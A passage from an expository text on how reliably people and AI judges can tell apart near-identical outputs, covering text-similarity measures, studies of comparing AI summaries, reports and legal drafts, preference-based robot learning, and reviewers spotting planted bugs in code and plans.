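Placing two texts side by side doesn't guarantee a better judgment either. Holmes and colleagues had teams of 12 to 15 examiners rank 60 answers to each of three History questions. Individual examiners' rankings matched the principal examiner's no more closely than ordinary marks did. Gill suggests that marks may have done well in the 2022 analysis because examiners had a mark scheme, whereas the examiners who graded so poorly in 2008 had to rely on their own idea of each grade. Checking each AI draft against a list of requirements may therefore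 work better than a quick overall comparison.

Combining many judgments helps. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, found that the number of judgments could explain any advantage that comparing English essays had over marking them. If 15 examiners each have a 60% chance of picking the better script and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 79% of the time. A person choosing alone between two equally close drafts would be right 60% of the time.

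## Experiments on near-identical AI texts

Exam candidates write separately, so two scripts with the same mark may not share a single sentence. Drafts from an AI system are usually much more alike, because they answer the same request and often come from the same model. Experimenters who want to study how readers choose between such drafts first need a way to measure how similar two texts are.

### Measuring how alike two texts are

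The simplest measures count shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the average length of the texts. "I am writing to give notice" and "This letter is to give notice" share "to give notice", which is three of the six words in each, so they score 0.5. BLEU counts shared runs of one to four words, so rephrasing lowers its score faster.

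Two texts can overlap heavily and still differ in a way that matters. "I will leave on 31 March" and "I intend to leave on 31 March" score 0.77 on ROUGE-L, well above the score for the two opening lines, but this is the change that could cost the tenant a month's rent.

Embedding similarity compares content instead of wording. A neural network converts each text into a list of numbers and is trained to give similar lists to texts with related content. The usual score treats two lists as vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. This method can detect a paraphrase that shares no words with the original. But two answers to the same question share a topic, so they can score high while giving different advice.

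There is no agreed unit for the difference between two texts, as there is the gram for weight. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks. The researchers often spoke of the "similarity" or "diversity" of a model's outputs but had no common definition of either, and one called judging them an "impression test". Another described stories with many different plots in which the boy was always Joe and the dog always Fido, and asked whether such stories were similar. They would be far apart on a measure of plot but close together on a measure of names.

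What people notice also depends on the display. In three experiments with 40 to 47 participants each, Reif and colleagues compared a plain list of outputs with a graph that merged their shared wording. People were more accurate with the graph when judging which of two sets of outputs was more varied, but more accurate with the list when looking for specific differences.

### How alike AI answers are

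Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 language models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The average embedding similarity between a model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time were versions of "time is a river". Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

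Answers paired at random scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues caution that these scores show the scale's range and are not a fair baseline for answers to the same request.

How similar AI answers appear depends considerably on the measure used. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 requests and compared them on 25 measures. The table gives average similarities on four of these, converted from the paper's reported distances. "Sentence matching" uses embeddings to pair each sentence in one answer with the closest sentence in the other, then averages the similarity scores. The last column gives each measure's correlation with people's ratings of how similar two answers were in meaning.

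| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | Correlation with ratings of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Sentence matching | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| BLEU | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.54 |

Two answers from the same model to an open-ended request are typically almost identical by embedding similarity but share little wording by BLEU. They are alike mainly in content, so a reader has many surface differences to notice. The tenant's four drafts, however, share most of their sentences and would score high on every measure in the table.

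Qiu and colleagues also compared models released in 2024 with 2026 models from the same five families. Answers from the same model had become more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models had become less alike on 14 of 21. Someone who asks one model for several versions therefore tends to get less variety than in 2024, at least from the fairly small open models they compared.

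### How people rate similarity

Qiu and colleagues also had eight people rate 90 pairs of answers from 1 (very different) to 5 (nearly identical), with three people rating each pair. The raters first judged overall similarity. A day later, they rated the same pairs separately for meaning (what the answers conveyed) and form (how they were written and laid out). The researchers had edited some answers to vary their form without changing the content.

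The raters agreed more about form than about meaning. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.61 for form, 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for meaning. Deciding whether two answers make the same recommendation takes more interpretation than seeing whether both use bullet points.

Inattention doesn't explain the low agreement on meaning. Each rater saw two catch pairs of identical answers, and 46 of the 48 ratings of these pairs were 5 and the other two were 4. Raters also saw three pairs a second time with the order reversed. They gave the same rating for meaning in 19 of 24 repeats, and no rating on any scale moved by more than one point. The numbers are small, and raters may have remembered some pairs, since they saw both versions in the same session. Still, the results suggest that each rater had a fairly stable view of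 how similar two answers were in meaning, and that these views differed between raters.

The overall similarity rating correlated with both meaning and form. The partial correlation was 0.71 for meaning, with form held constant, and 0.33 for form, with meaning held constant. Embedding similarity did not correlate significantly with ratings of form.

Similarity, correctness and preference can be only loosely related, as one pair of answers shows. Two models explained what a linear graph is in mathematics, and their answers had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but raters gave them only 2 out of 5 for overall similarity. One answer was long and correct, while the other was short and wrongly stated that every point in the graph connects to two others. In its own example, the end points connect to only one. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate the quality of the answers, and the wrong one averaged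 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for the correct one.

Jiang and colleagues also collected preferences, asking 25 people to compare each of 500 pairs of answers. People often disagreed about which was better, and for some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly across the possible responses. Each person judged a pair only once, so we cannot tell whether people were guessing or had opposite tastes. The same is true of the group choices that Si analysed.

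Automatic quality scores also matched human ratings less closely when the answers were similar in quality. Even a good scoring system would show some of this drop, because random error accounts for more of the variation when the answers differ less in quality, and this lowers correlations.

### Choosing between two models' summaries

*Compare without Despair* (Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta, 2024) directly tested whether readers choose less consistently when outputs are harder to tell apart. The models it used were all released by the end of 2023 and are now far behind current systems, but the design is still informative.

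They defined a quantity called separability for each text to be summarised. Two models, A and B, each write five summaries of it. Let *R*_AA be the average similarity among A's summaries, *R*_BB the average among B's, and *R*_AB the average similarity between a summary by A and one by B. Then

separability = max(*R*_AA, *R*_BB) − *R*_AB.

For example, if A's summaries have an average similarity of 0.9 to one another, B's have 0.8, and the average similarity between A's and B's summaries is 0.7, separability is 0.2. Separability is high when at least one model writes consistently in a way the other does not. Ghosh and colleagues measured similarity with a score that matches the embeddings of individual words and penalizes differences in length.

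The raters were 30 workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. A rater read a news article or a short dialogue, then compared five pairs of summaries, with one summary from each model in every pair. The rater chose the better summary in each pair or answered "no preference". The order within each pair was random. Three raters judged each of 200 texts, which produced 600 sets of five judgments.

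| Models compared | Texts | Average separability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-7B | 50 news articles | about 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-7B | 50 dialogues | intermediate |
| Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B | 50 dialogues | intermediate |
| GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5-XXL | 50 news articles | about 0.7 |

Ghosh and colleagues scored a set's consistency as 0 if the rater preferred each model at least once. Otherwise, the score was the share of the five judgments that expressed a preference. Four choices of A and one "no preference" therefore scored 0.8, while four choices of A and one of B scored 0.

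Consistency rose with separability. At a separability of 0.2 or less, most sets were inconsistent. At about 0.4, fewer than half were inconsistent for every combination of models and texts. Three AI judges comparing the same summaries showed a similar pattern overall, but their judgments between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B remained inconsistent even at higher separability.

Consistency depended on the models compared and the type of text, as well as on separability. Raters were more consistent when comparing GPT-3.5 with FLAN-T5-XXL than when comparing other pairs, even at low separability. They were less consistent on dialogues than on news at every level of separability. GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5-XXL differed in capability as well as style, so a larger quality gap may explain the greater consistency on that pair.

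Ghosh and colleagues suggest giving comparisons with low separability less weight when ranking models. With their settings, a comparison with a separability of 0.7 counts almost four times as much as one with 0.2. This may produce steadier rankings, but a measure of similarity cannot show whether a summary is good. For example, the same model wrote two nearly identical summaries of an article about Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, but one put the number of killings in 2014 at over 3,000 and the other at 424.

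### Whether the choices were arbitrary

On 100 news articles, raters chose the same model across all five pairs 46% of the time, far more often than they would have if their choices were arbitrary. If a rater flipped a coin for each pair and never answered "no preference", all five choices would favour the same model with probability 2 × (½)⁵, or about 6%. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless present the 46% as an example of how arbitrary preference judgments can be.

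Now suppose that the rater prefers one model's summary with probability *p* each time. The five choices then agree with probability

*p*⁵ + (1 − *p*)⁵,

which equals 46% when *p* is about 86%. A preference that strong is well above the 75% that defines a JND, and it still produces at least one contrary choice in more than half of all sets. Requiring five choices out of five is a severe test.

The 86% estimate is based on the assumption that preferences were equally strong on every article. If raters always favoured one model in 42% of the sets and chose at random in the other 58%, the result would also be 46%, but the average preference would be only 71%. Any variation in strength between sets lowers the average below 86%, so 86% is best read as an upper limit.

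Such variation is likely, because the 100 articles appear to combine the news comparisons with the lowest and highest separability. Suppose raters chose the same model in 70% of the sets comparing GPT-3.5 with FLAN-T5-XXL. The figure for GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-7B would then be 22%, which corresponds to a preference of about 74% on each pair, just below one JND but clearly better than guessing.

Ties also complicate the comparison with chance. If raters answered "no preference" 30% of the time and otherwise flipped a coin, they would choose the same model all five times in only 1% of sets. But they would not contradict themselves in 23% of sets, because some of the judgments that could have conflicted would be ties. The right baseline depends on whether the 46% includes sets with ties.

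A more basic problem is that the five pairs contained different summaries. The quality of a model's summaries varies, so model A's summary may be better in four pairs and model B's in the fifth. A reader who judged every pair correctly would then be counted as inconsistent.

Thurstone's model gives an estimate of how large this effect could be. If the quality of each model's summaries varies with standard deviation *t*, and model A's are better on average by 0.9*t*, then A's summary is the better one in Φ(0.9/√2), or 74%, of pairs. A reader who made no errors would choose the same model in all five pairs in only 22% of sets.

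Low consistency in this experiment therefore shows that it is hard to tell which model is better from a few summaries. To measure how well readers can choose between two particular summaries, the experimenter would have to show the same pair again.

Separability has a related limitation, since it describes two models' sets of outputs rather than any one pair. If the average similarities are 0.90 within each model and 0.85 between them, separability is 0.05 and all the summaries are nearly alike. If they are 0.40 and 0.35, separability is still 0.05, but the summaries differ widely and a reader might find it easy to choose between two of them. Low separability therefore does not mean that the texts are near-identical, and the rise in consistency with separability is not a psychometric function for a reader choosing between drafts.

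### Experts comparing long reports

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied reports from deep-research systems, which search the literature and write long answers with citations. Five experts, four of them in computer science, read sets of three reports on the same question and ranked each set with gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes and yielded three pairwise comparisons. Two experts judged every set, so the researchers could compare their answers on 600 pairs.

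The experts gave the same answer on 55.0% of pairs across all six systems. They agreed on 55.3% of pairs from the two top-ranked systems, which were versions of the same tool, and on 73.1% of pairs from the top-ranked and bottom-ranked systems. Experts therefore seem to agree less when systems are close in quality, as one would expect. But six systems make 15 pairings, so 600 pairs provide only about 40 for each. With samples of that size, the difference between 55.3% and 73.1% is less than two standard errors.

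The experts could agree on only 55% of pairs and still be far from guessing, because Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement when one expert declared a tie and the other chose a winner. They report that agreement rises to 82.9% when such cases receive half credit. Half credit could raise 55.0% to at most 77.5%, so the reported figure fits full credit better. If they gave full credit, only one expert declared a tie in about 28% of pairs, and the two chose opposite winners in only 17%. If each expert had declared ties at random in 17% of pairs and guessed the rest, such ties would have been equally common, but the experts would have chosen opposite winners in about 34% of pairs.

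The experts disagreed partly because they valued different things. In a separate exercise, they ranked reports and also scored them on relevance, coverage and citations. One expert's rankings most closely followed their own scores for relevance and coverage, while another expert gave much more weight to how well citations supported the claims. Experts with such different standards could disagree even if each ranked the reports consistently.

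Individual judgments were also less firm than the rankings suggest. Hwang and colleagues asked experts to review 151 cases where they and an AI judge had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant to the question. The experts kept their original answer only 15 to 17% of the time. Otherwise they adopted the AI judge's answer or called the difference subjective. They could often read the AI judge's reasons first, so persuasion may explain some of these changes.

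### Sorting answers of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of answers of equal quality to test whether AI models favour their own. Two AI judges scored 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Two answers to the same question counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

In one such pair, scored 9.25 and 9.375, both answers recommend cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it. They differ in presentation and in minor tips, such as using a toothbrush afterwards.

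To check the cut-off, three experts sorted 1,000 answers, ten per question, into groups of equivalent quality. The selection favoured answers whose scores were close. The experts agreed substantially, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Their majority grouping matched the automatic labels of "equal" or "unequal" for 79.8% of pairs.

How impressive that match is depends on how many pairs were labelled equal. If each method had labelled 70% of pairs "equal" at random, they would have matched 58% of the time. The two methods also cannot match perfectly. Under the cut-off, an answer scoring 9.25 is equal to one scoring 9.0 and to one scoring 9.5, but those two are not equal to each other, as with Luce's cups of coffee. Sorting into groups doesn't allow this, because if A is grouped with B and B with C, then A is grouped with C.

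The 0.25 cut-off that Yang, Hu and colleagues call a perceptual threshold is the smallest step on the AI judges' scale, not a measured limit on the differences people can notice. The two judges' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average.

The researchers avoided forced choice because it makes people name a winner even when the difference is negligible, which they regarded as a source of noise. Sorting answers into groups suited their purpose of assembling equal pairs. But forced choice has an advantage for measuring a threshold, because people may choose the better of two answers more than half the time even when they would put both in the same group. Sorting would miss that ability, and its results also depend on how large a difference each expert thinks worth recording.

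### Legal texts at three quality levels

The closest experiment to a test of whether people can tell AI texts apart comes from law. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnity clause or preparing questions for jurors. They instructed one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to produce work that was "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis. The model wrote 50 versions for each task at each level.

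Fifty-one practising lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience then made 1,530 forced choices between texts from different levels. They chose the higher-level text 66.9% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.65 JNDs in Thurstone's model.

This average covers pairs from neighbouring levels and pairs two levels apart. If the steps between levels were equal, 66.9% overall would mean about 63% for neighbouring levels and 75% for "excellent" against "intermediate". The whole range from "intermediate" to "excellent" would then be about one JND for these lawyers. The researchers deliberately made the choices difficult. An AI judge agreed with the intended order up to 90% of the time when they varied quality in other ways, such as by using models of different sizes, compared with 69% and 67% for the two neighbouring pairs in the version they adopted.

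The lawyers did worse when they scored texts one at a time against a detailed list of criteria written by legal experts. The text from the higher level then got the higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, and each evaluation took a median of 4.7 minutes instead of 1.9. In the exam studies, by contrast, marks made with a mark scheme were usually at least as informative as comparisons. The reason may be that a checklist helps readers find only the differences it covers, and the legal experts' criteria did not necessarily reward the six qualities that the researchers had varied. About three-quarters of the comparisons between texts from different levels on single criteria were ties.

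The 66.9% may also partly reflect length, because texts from higher levels were usually longer and lawyers could have chosen correctly by favouring the longer text. To estimate this effect, the researchers regenerated the lower-quality text in some pairs to reverse which text was longer. Returning lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs. If being longer helps an "excellent" text as much as being shorter harms it, as the analysis assumes, length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance.

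Applying this to the main result would attribute about 11 of the 16.9 percentage points above chance to length. Without those points, the lawyers would choose the higher level about 56% of the time, a gap of only 0.2 JNDs. That estimate may be too low, because a legal analysis that covers more exceptions and unusual cases is usually longer, so some of the effect of length may be an effect of quality. The true figure for texts of equal length could lie anywhere between 56% and 66.9%.

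A lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the other lawyers in 66.2% of cases. Lawyers who compared the same levels on the same task generally saw different versions, so this figure measures agreement about levels, not about particular texts. As in the summary experiment, some choices counted as wrong may have been right, because an unusually good text written to the "intermediate" instruction can be better than a weak one written to the "excellent" instruction.

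Pooling the choices made the intended order much clearer. There were about 17 choices for each pair of levels on each task. If each had an independent 66.9% chance of favouring the higher level, the majority would favour it about 93% of the time. In the data, the ranking from the pooled choices had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order. A law firm could therefore learn from many such choices which instructions produce better drafts, even though one lawyer's choice between two drafts is weak evidence about either.

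### The missing curve for AI text

None of these experiments traces a full psychometric function for choices between AI texts. Ghosh and colleagues measured consistency across a range of separability, but their scale describes pairs of models. Hwang and colleagues' figures for the closest and most distant systems give two rough points on a quality scale whose distances have not been measured. Yang, Chen and colleagues used forced choice and built the differences into the texts, which is much closer to what is needed to trace the function. But their three levels give at most three sizes of difference, and nobody has measured the distances between the levels independently of readers' or AI judges' choices.

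Individual readers also gave too few answers to measure their accuracy precisely. The lawyers averaged 30 comparisons each, spread over different tasks and levels. An accuracy of 66.9% over 30 comparisons has a standard error of almost 9 percentage points, and the uncertainty is larger for a lawyer's accuracy at each level.

Qiu and colleagues showed that catch pairs and reversed repeats are practical with ordinary AI answers. The legal experiment showed that researchers can produce many versions at an intended level and vary their length independently. An experiment could estimate a threshold for each reader by combining these methods with planted errors, as in the illustrative design for letters, and keeping the texts equal in length.

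## Robot behaviour, plans and code

Engineers can measure some differences in a walking robot's behaviour in physical units, such as the height of its body in centimetres and its tilt in degrees, whereas differences between texts have no unit apart from readers' judgments. It is also useful for engineers to know which differences people can distinguish, because in preference-based reinforcement learning a robot learns how to move from people's choices between pairs of movements, and it learns nothing from a pair that nobody can rank.

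### A threshold for walking robots

Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, tested how well people rank videos of a simulated four-legged robot. They trained the robot to walk in 25 ways, combining five body heights from 29 to 61 cm with five angles of tilt from −8 to 8 degrees. The target was a level body at 45 cm.

Five people each judged the same 105 pairs of videos in random order. A reference video at the top of the screen showed the target, and participants said which of the two videos below came closer to it. They could answer "Left is better", "Right is better" or "Can't decide". They had to consider both height and tilt but could decide which mattered more.

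The researchers calculated how far each walk was from the target. With two features, their formula is

error = (|*h* − *h*₀| + |*t* − *t*₀|) / √2,

where *h* is height, *t* is tilt, and *h*₀ and *t*₀ are the target values. Each feature runs from 0 to 1, covering 40 cm of height or 20 degrees of tilt. The gap between two walks is the difference between their errors:

gap = |error(left) − error(right)|.

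For example, a level robot at 53 cm is 8 cm too high, or 0.2 on the scale, so its error is 0.14. A robot at 61 cm with a tilt of 8 degrees has an error of 0.57. The two errors differ by about 0.42.

At the smallest gaps, participants answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time. That share fell as the gap grew, and nobody gave that answer at gaps above 0.4. When participants chose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every gap size, and always right at gaps above 0.3.

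These figures aren't directly comparable with forced-choice results, because the "can't decide" option removes the hardest cases. If the undecided 60% had been forced to guess, and the other 40% were right exactly 80% of the time, 62% of answers at the smallest gaps would have been correct (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 80%).

This estimate is probably low, because people who did choose were right more than 80% of the time, and undecided people may still have a faint impression of which option is better. The "about equal" model that Bıyık and colleagues used, fitted to the same percentages, predicts 70% correct in a forced choice. On a logistic curve, 62% and 70% correspond to about 0.45 and 0.77 JNDs, so even the smallest gaps may have been a substantial fraction of a JND.

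The JND is probably below 0.3. Above that gap, everyone who chose was right, so forced-choice accuracy would reach 75% even if half the answers were still "can't decide". This upper limit is loose, since a gap of 0.3 is equivalent to 17 cm of body height. Kadokawa and colleagues' value of 0.4 reflects a stricter standard, because it is the gap above which none of the five participants hesitated.

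Five people are too few to show how much thresholds vary in the population. The participants also had a reference video to match. Someone choosing by their own taste has to compare each walk with an ideal they may never have seen, which is probably harder.

In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) labelled 60 pairs of 1.5-second clips themselves at each size of gap, then compared their choices with a computed score for running or walking. Here too, the choices matched the score less often as the gap shrank. The researchers knew the tasks well, so other people might do worse.

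### Equally good walks can look different

Two robots can look very different and still be equally far from the target. If the target height is 45 cm, a level robot at 37 cm is 8 cm too low and one at 53 cm is 8 cm too high. Anyone can see the 16 cm difference in height, but there is no quality gap. Kadokawa and colleagues stress that people may therefore fail to rank two movements even when they can easily tell them apart.

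The formula also reflects a judgment about how much height and tilt matter. With the ranges the researchers chose, an 8 cm error in height counts as much as a 4-degree tilt. The formula therefore gives a better score to a robot at the right height that tilts by 4 degrees than to a level robot that is 16 cm too high. A participant who particularly dislikes tilting might see both robots clearly and still choose the level one, which would count as a wrong answer. Some of the wrong answers may therefore reflect different priorities.

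A computer could in principle do the labelling. Kadokawa and colleagues tried GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, giving it three frames from each video. It tended to pick a side even with little basis, so they added a statistical test that turned weak differences into "can't decide". With pairs from an ordinary training method, 47% of answers were undecided and 62% of the rest were right. GPT-5 did much better with the easier pairs from their own method, which favours movements that people can rank. Only 24% of those answers were undecided, and 85% of the rest were right.

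### Why a robot might ask about identical options

A robot that learns from people's choices has to select which pairs of options to show them. One earlier approach, volume removal, starts with a large set of possible preferences. Each answer makes some of them less plausible, and the robot shows the pair whose answer should eliminate the most.

Bıyık and colleagues proved in 2019 that this rule has a serious flaw. Let *m* be the probability that the person picks option A, averaged over all the preferences that the robot considers possible. For two options, the volume removal score is

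1 − *m*² − (1 − *m*)² = 2*m*(1 − *m*),

which is highest when *m* is ½. If A and B are identical, the person picks each half the time whatever their preferences, so *m* is ½ and the pair gets the highest possible score. The answer tells the robot nothing.

Suppose instead that half of the possible preferences strongly favour A and the other half strongly favour B. The value of *m* is again ½, but now the answer shows which half contains the person's real preference. Volume removal gives this useful pair the same score as the identical pair because it measures only how well the robot can predict the answer. Maximizing information gain also accounts for how uncertain the person would be, so it gives the identical pair zero bits and the useful pair one bit.

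When a person chooses between two speeds for a robot reaching for a plate, volume removal gives the same score to a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second as to one between 2.5 and 7.5, because both split the range of possible speeds at 5. But the two answers provide different amounts of information. Suppose the person picks the better speed 75% of the time when it is 1 metre per second closer to their ideal than the other. Under a logistic model, their answer then provides about 0.009 bits on average for the nearly identical pair and about 0.77 bits for the other.

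Volume removal had still worked well in earlier studies. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the search for the highest score usually stopped at a pair that scored higher than its neighbours before reaching the identical pair.

They then tested the two methods with people. Fifteen participants judged simulated driving and a simulated robot tossing objects into baskets, and 12 judged a real Fetch robot, which has a mobile base and one arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had selected each question. They rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks. With these questions, they also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, although this difference was statistically significant only in the two simulations.

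At the end of each simulated task, participants compared movements based on what the robot had learned by each method and significantly preferred the one from information gain. This suggests that the easier questions also taught the robot more. The study didn't measure a JND, because it recorded whether people felt they could tell the options apart and had no correct answers to check their responses against.

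### What later work changed

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) switched to information gain because of this result, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) extended the method to neural networks. Another popular method trains several copies of a reward model and has people compare the pairs on which the copies disagree most, but the original problem reappeared there. Mu, Luan and colleagues showed, under simplifying assumptions, that the copies disagree more as the true scores of two movements get closer, so the method tends to select pairs that people find hard to rank.

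*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested an alternative to choosing pairs by disagreement, which learns from earlier answers which movements people can distinguish. On a simulated two-legged walker, the researchers could label 53% of the pairs chosen by disagreement, and they labelled 67% of those correctly. They could label 63% of the pairs chosen by the new method, and 87% of those labels were correct. If they had guessed on the pairs they skipped, their overall accuracy would have been about 59% with disagreement and 73% with the new method. These are averages of only three runs, and accuracy varied by several percentage points between runs.

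In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out a weakness of choosing questions by information gain. Once a robot has nearly worked out what a person wants, its most informative questions tend to concern movements the person doesn't like, so the person sees no improvement even though the robot is learning. Their method generates movements near the current favourite, sorts them into clusters and shows the centre of each cluster, so the options are good and reasonably distinct. Participants who taught robots to hand over objects and make expressive gestures preferred this method.

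Another revision concerns how people make errors. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, assume that a person's judgment of an option becomes noisier the further the option is from their ideal. If *e*_A and *e*_B are the squared distances of two options from the ideal, the probability of picking A is

P(A) = F([*e*_B − *e*_A] / [σ√(*e*_A² + *e*_B²)]),

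where F is a curve such as the logistic and σ sets the amount of noise. Multiplying both distances by the same number leaves the probability unchanged, so this is a form of Weber's law. If people pick the better option 75% of the time when the squared distances are 1 and 2, the logistic version predicts only 54% when they are 11 and 12.

Kadokawa and colleagues, by contrast, define the gap as an absolute difference, which implies that choosing between two bad walks is no harder than choosing between two good ones if the difference in error is the same. Comparing pairs of their videos with the same gap but different average errors could help test which assumption is better. Until someone does this, the Weber-like version remains a plausible assumption about people, because its threshold has not been measured.

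### Fredkin's paradox and hidden consequences

The physicist Edward Fredkin observed that people find it harder to choose between two options the more equally attractive they seem, even though the choice then matters less. This became known as Fredkin's paradox because it implies that people may spend the most time on their least important decisions. The usual advice is to stop deliberating and pick one.

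The argument is sound if the person can see everything that makes one option better than the other. In Thurstone's model, guessing between nearly equal drafts does little harm for the same reason. But plans and code often have consequences that aren't apparent on a first reading, so two options can seem equally attractive when one is much worse.

Suppose an AI system offers a company two plans for moving its records to a new server. One checks the new copy before deleting the old one, and the other deletes the old copy first. The plans have the same cost, schedule and steps, and a manager who skims them sees no difference. If there is a 1% chance that the new copy is faulty, and losing the records would cost $500,000, the second plan has an expected loss of $5,000. Choosing by coin flip has an expected loss of $2,500.

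Someone who suspects a hidden difference but has no idea which plan it affects has no reason to favour either plan. Fredkin's argument is right about that pick. Whether to look more closely first is a separate decision. If there is a 10% chance that one of two plans hides a $5,000 disadvantage, and a check would find it 80% of the time, the check is worth

0.10 × 0.80 × $2,500 = $200.

If one plan also had a visible advantage of $6,000, the same check would be worth nothing, because finding the hidden $5,000 could not change the choice. Checks for hidden consequences are therefore most useful when the options look nearly equal, which is when the paradox seems to imply that one should move on.

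Working out how much time a decision deserves also takes time, as does working out how long to spend on that, and so on. A fixed routine, such as always testing code before using it, avoids this regress but leads to some unnecessary checks. Bıyık and colleagues' robot follows a formal rule of this kind and stops asking questions when the information it expects from the best question is worth less than the burden of asking it. The rule counts only information about what the person wants, so it would not reveal a hidden fault in a plan.

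Indecision itself can also cause harm. *Buridan's Principle*, by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, describes drivers who can't decide quickly enough whether to stop at a yellow light. Lamport suspects that such hesitation causes serious accidents, including some in which a driver hits a telephone pole after failing to choose between left and right, even though either would have been fine.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) note in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that different descriptions of a person's preferences can lead a robot to behave in exactly the same way. Asking the person to settle such differences wastes their effort. The researchers therefore propose asking only about differences that would affect something of interest, such as how the robot ranks its possible movements.

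### What reviewers notice in code and plans

Code provides some of the clearest examples of outputs that look almost the same but have very different consequences. One of the bugs in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) is in a program for aircraft maintenance. An aircraft needs servicing when it reaches its limit on either flying hours or flight cycles, but the faulty program waits until it has reached both. The faulty version can differ from the correct one by a single word, "and" instead of "or".

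To connect bug-finding with forced choice, suppose a reviewer sees two programs, one of which has a fault. If the reviewer notices the fault with probability *q* and otherwise guesses, the chance of choosing the sound program is

*q* + (1 − *q*)/2.

If two programs are equally appealing apart from a fault in one, a reviewer who notices the fault half the time and otherwise guesses will choose the correct program 75% of the time. A reviewer who notices it one time in five will choose correctly 60% of the time. If the faulty program looks neater and the second reviewer picks it 70% of the time after missing the fault, that 60% falls to 44%, which is worse than chance.

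The aircraft bug comes from a test of AI reviewers. Each experiment used five short Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found all five textbook bugs in every run, including an error in the rule for leap years. Other bugs broke only the conventions of a particular field, such as aviation, tax or insurance. When four models from three families reviewed these bugs, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model family and how obscure the convention was. A reviewer who doesn't know a convention can therefore be unable to detect a bug that breaks it, even when the faulty code is in plain view.

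The insurance bug shows how such a fault can add up. The program divides an annual premium by 365 even in a leap year. For 100 days of cover at $1,200 a year, that gives $328.77 instead of $327.87. The difference is 90 cents, but over a million such policies it comes to about $900,000.

Even a careful comparison of two plans can't reveal some faults, because they conflict with requirements the reader has never seen. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) used a seeding agent to plant nine defects in each of 47 software design documents. Three were visible in the text, three were missing decisions, and three contradicted requirements that appeared only in an earlier conversation. Even a perfect reader couldn't recognise the contradictions without the conversation, so the researchers treated low detection in that condition as a check that the experiment was working.

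Evidence about human reviewers is thinner. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people worked with AI agents on everyday tasks, and some could edit the agent's plan before it ran. One plan had a wording error that should have led them to split a step, but not everyone who could edit the plan noticed the error and made the split. The paper suggests, as a limitation, that participants may also have overlooked steps that were wrong but convincing. That observation doesn't provide a detection rate for errors of a known size.

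*First Come First Served* (2022) used a design much closer to what measuring a threshold requires. Participants reviewed a change to five files of code without knowing that two contained planted defects. One defect was in the first file and the other in the last, and the defects swapped places in half of the design. Because each defect appeared in both positions, the experimenters could separate how hard it was to find from the effect of its position on the screen. Adding versions with larger and smaller defects would test how detection changes with the size of the difference.

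Records of real reviews are harder to interpret. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) is a case-control study of Chromium OS, an open-source operating system. Such studies compare cases that have an outcome, such as a missed defect, with cases that don't, to find what makes the outcome more likely. They don't show how often reviewers miss defects, because the researchers choose how many cases of each kind to include.

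### Making the difference visible

Software that highlights changed lines would make the switch from "or" to "and" obvious, but as with letters, a reviewer would still have to know which word is right. A highlighted change in code may be an improvement, a fault or neither, whereas every difference that became easier to see in Testolina and colleagues' enlarged images was a defect.

An explanation can direct attention to the relevant feature. In the user study for *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), some participants read a description of a feature, such as the robot's distance from a laptop, before they compared the robot's movements. The researchers expected this to make the questions easier and the answers more useful. For plans, the equivalent would be a note such as "Plan B deletes the old records before checking the new copy". The reader would then see the consequence as well as the changed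 words, but a person or system has to identify that consequence first.

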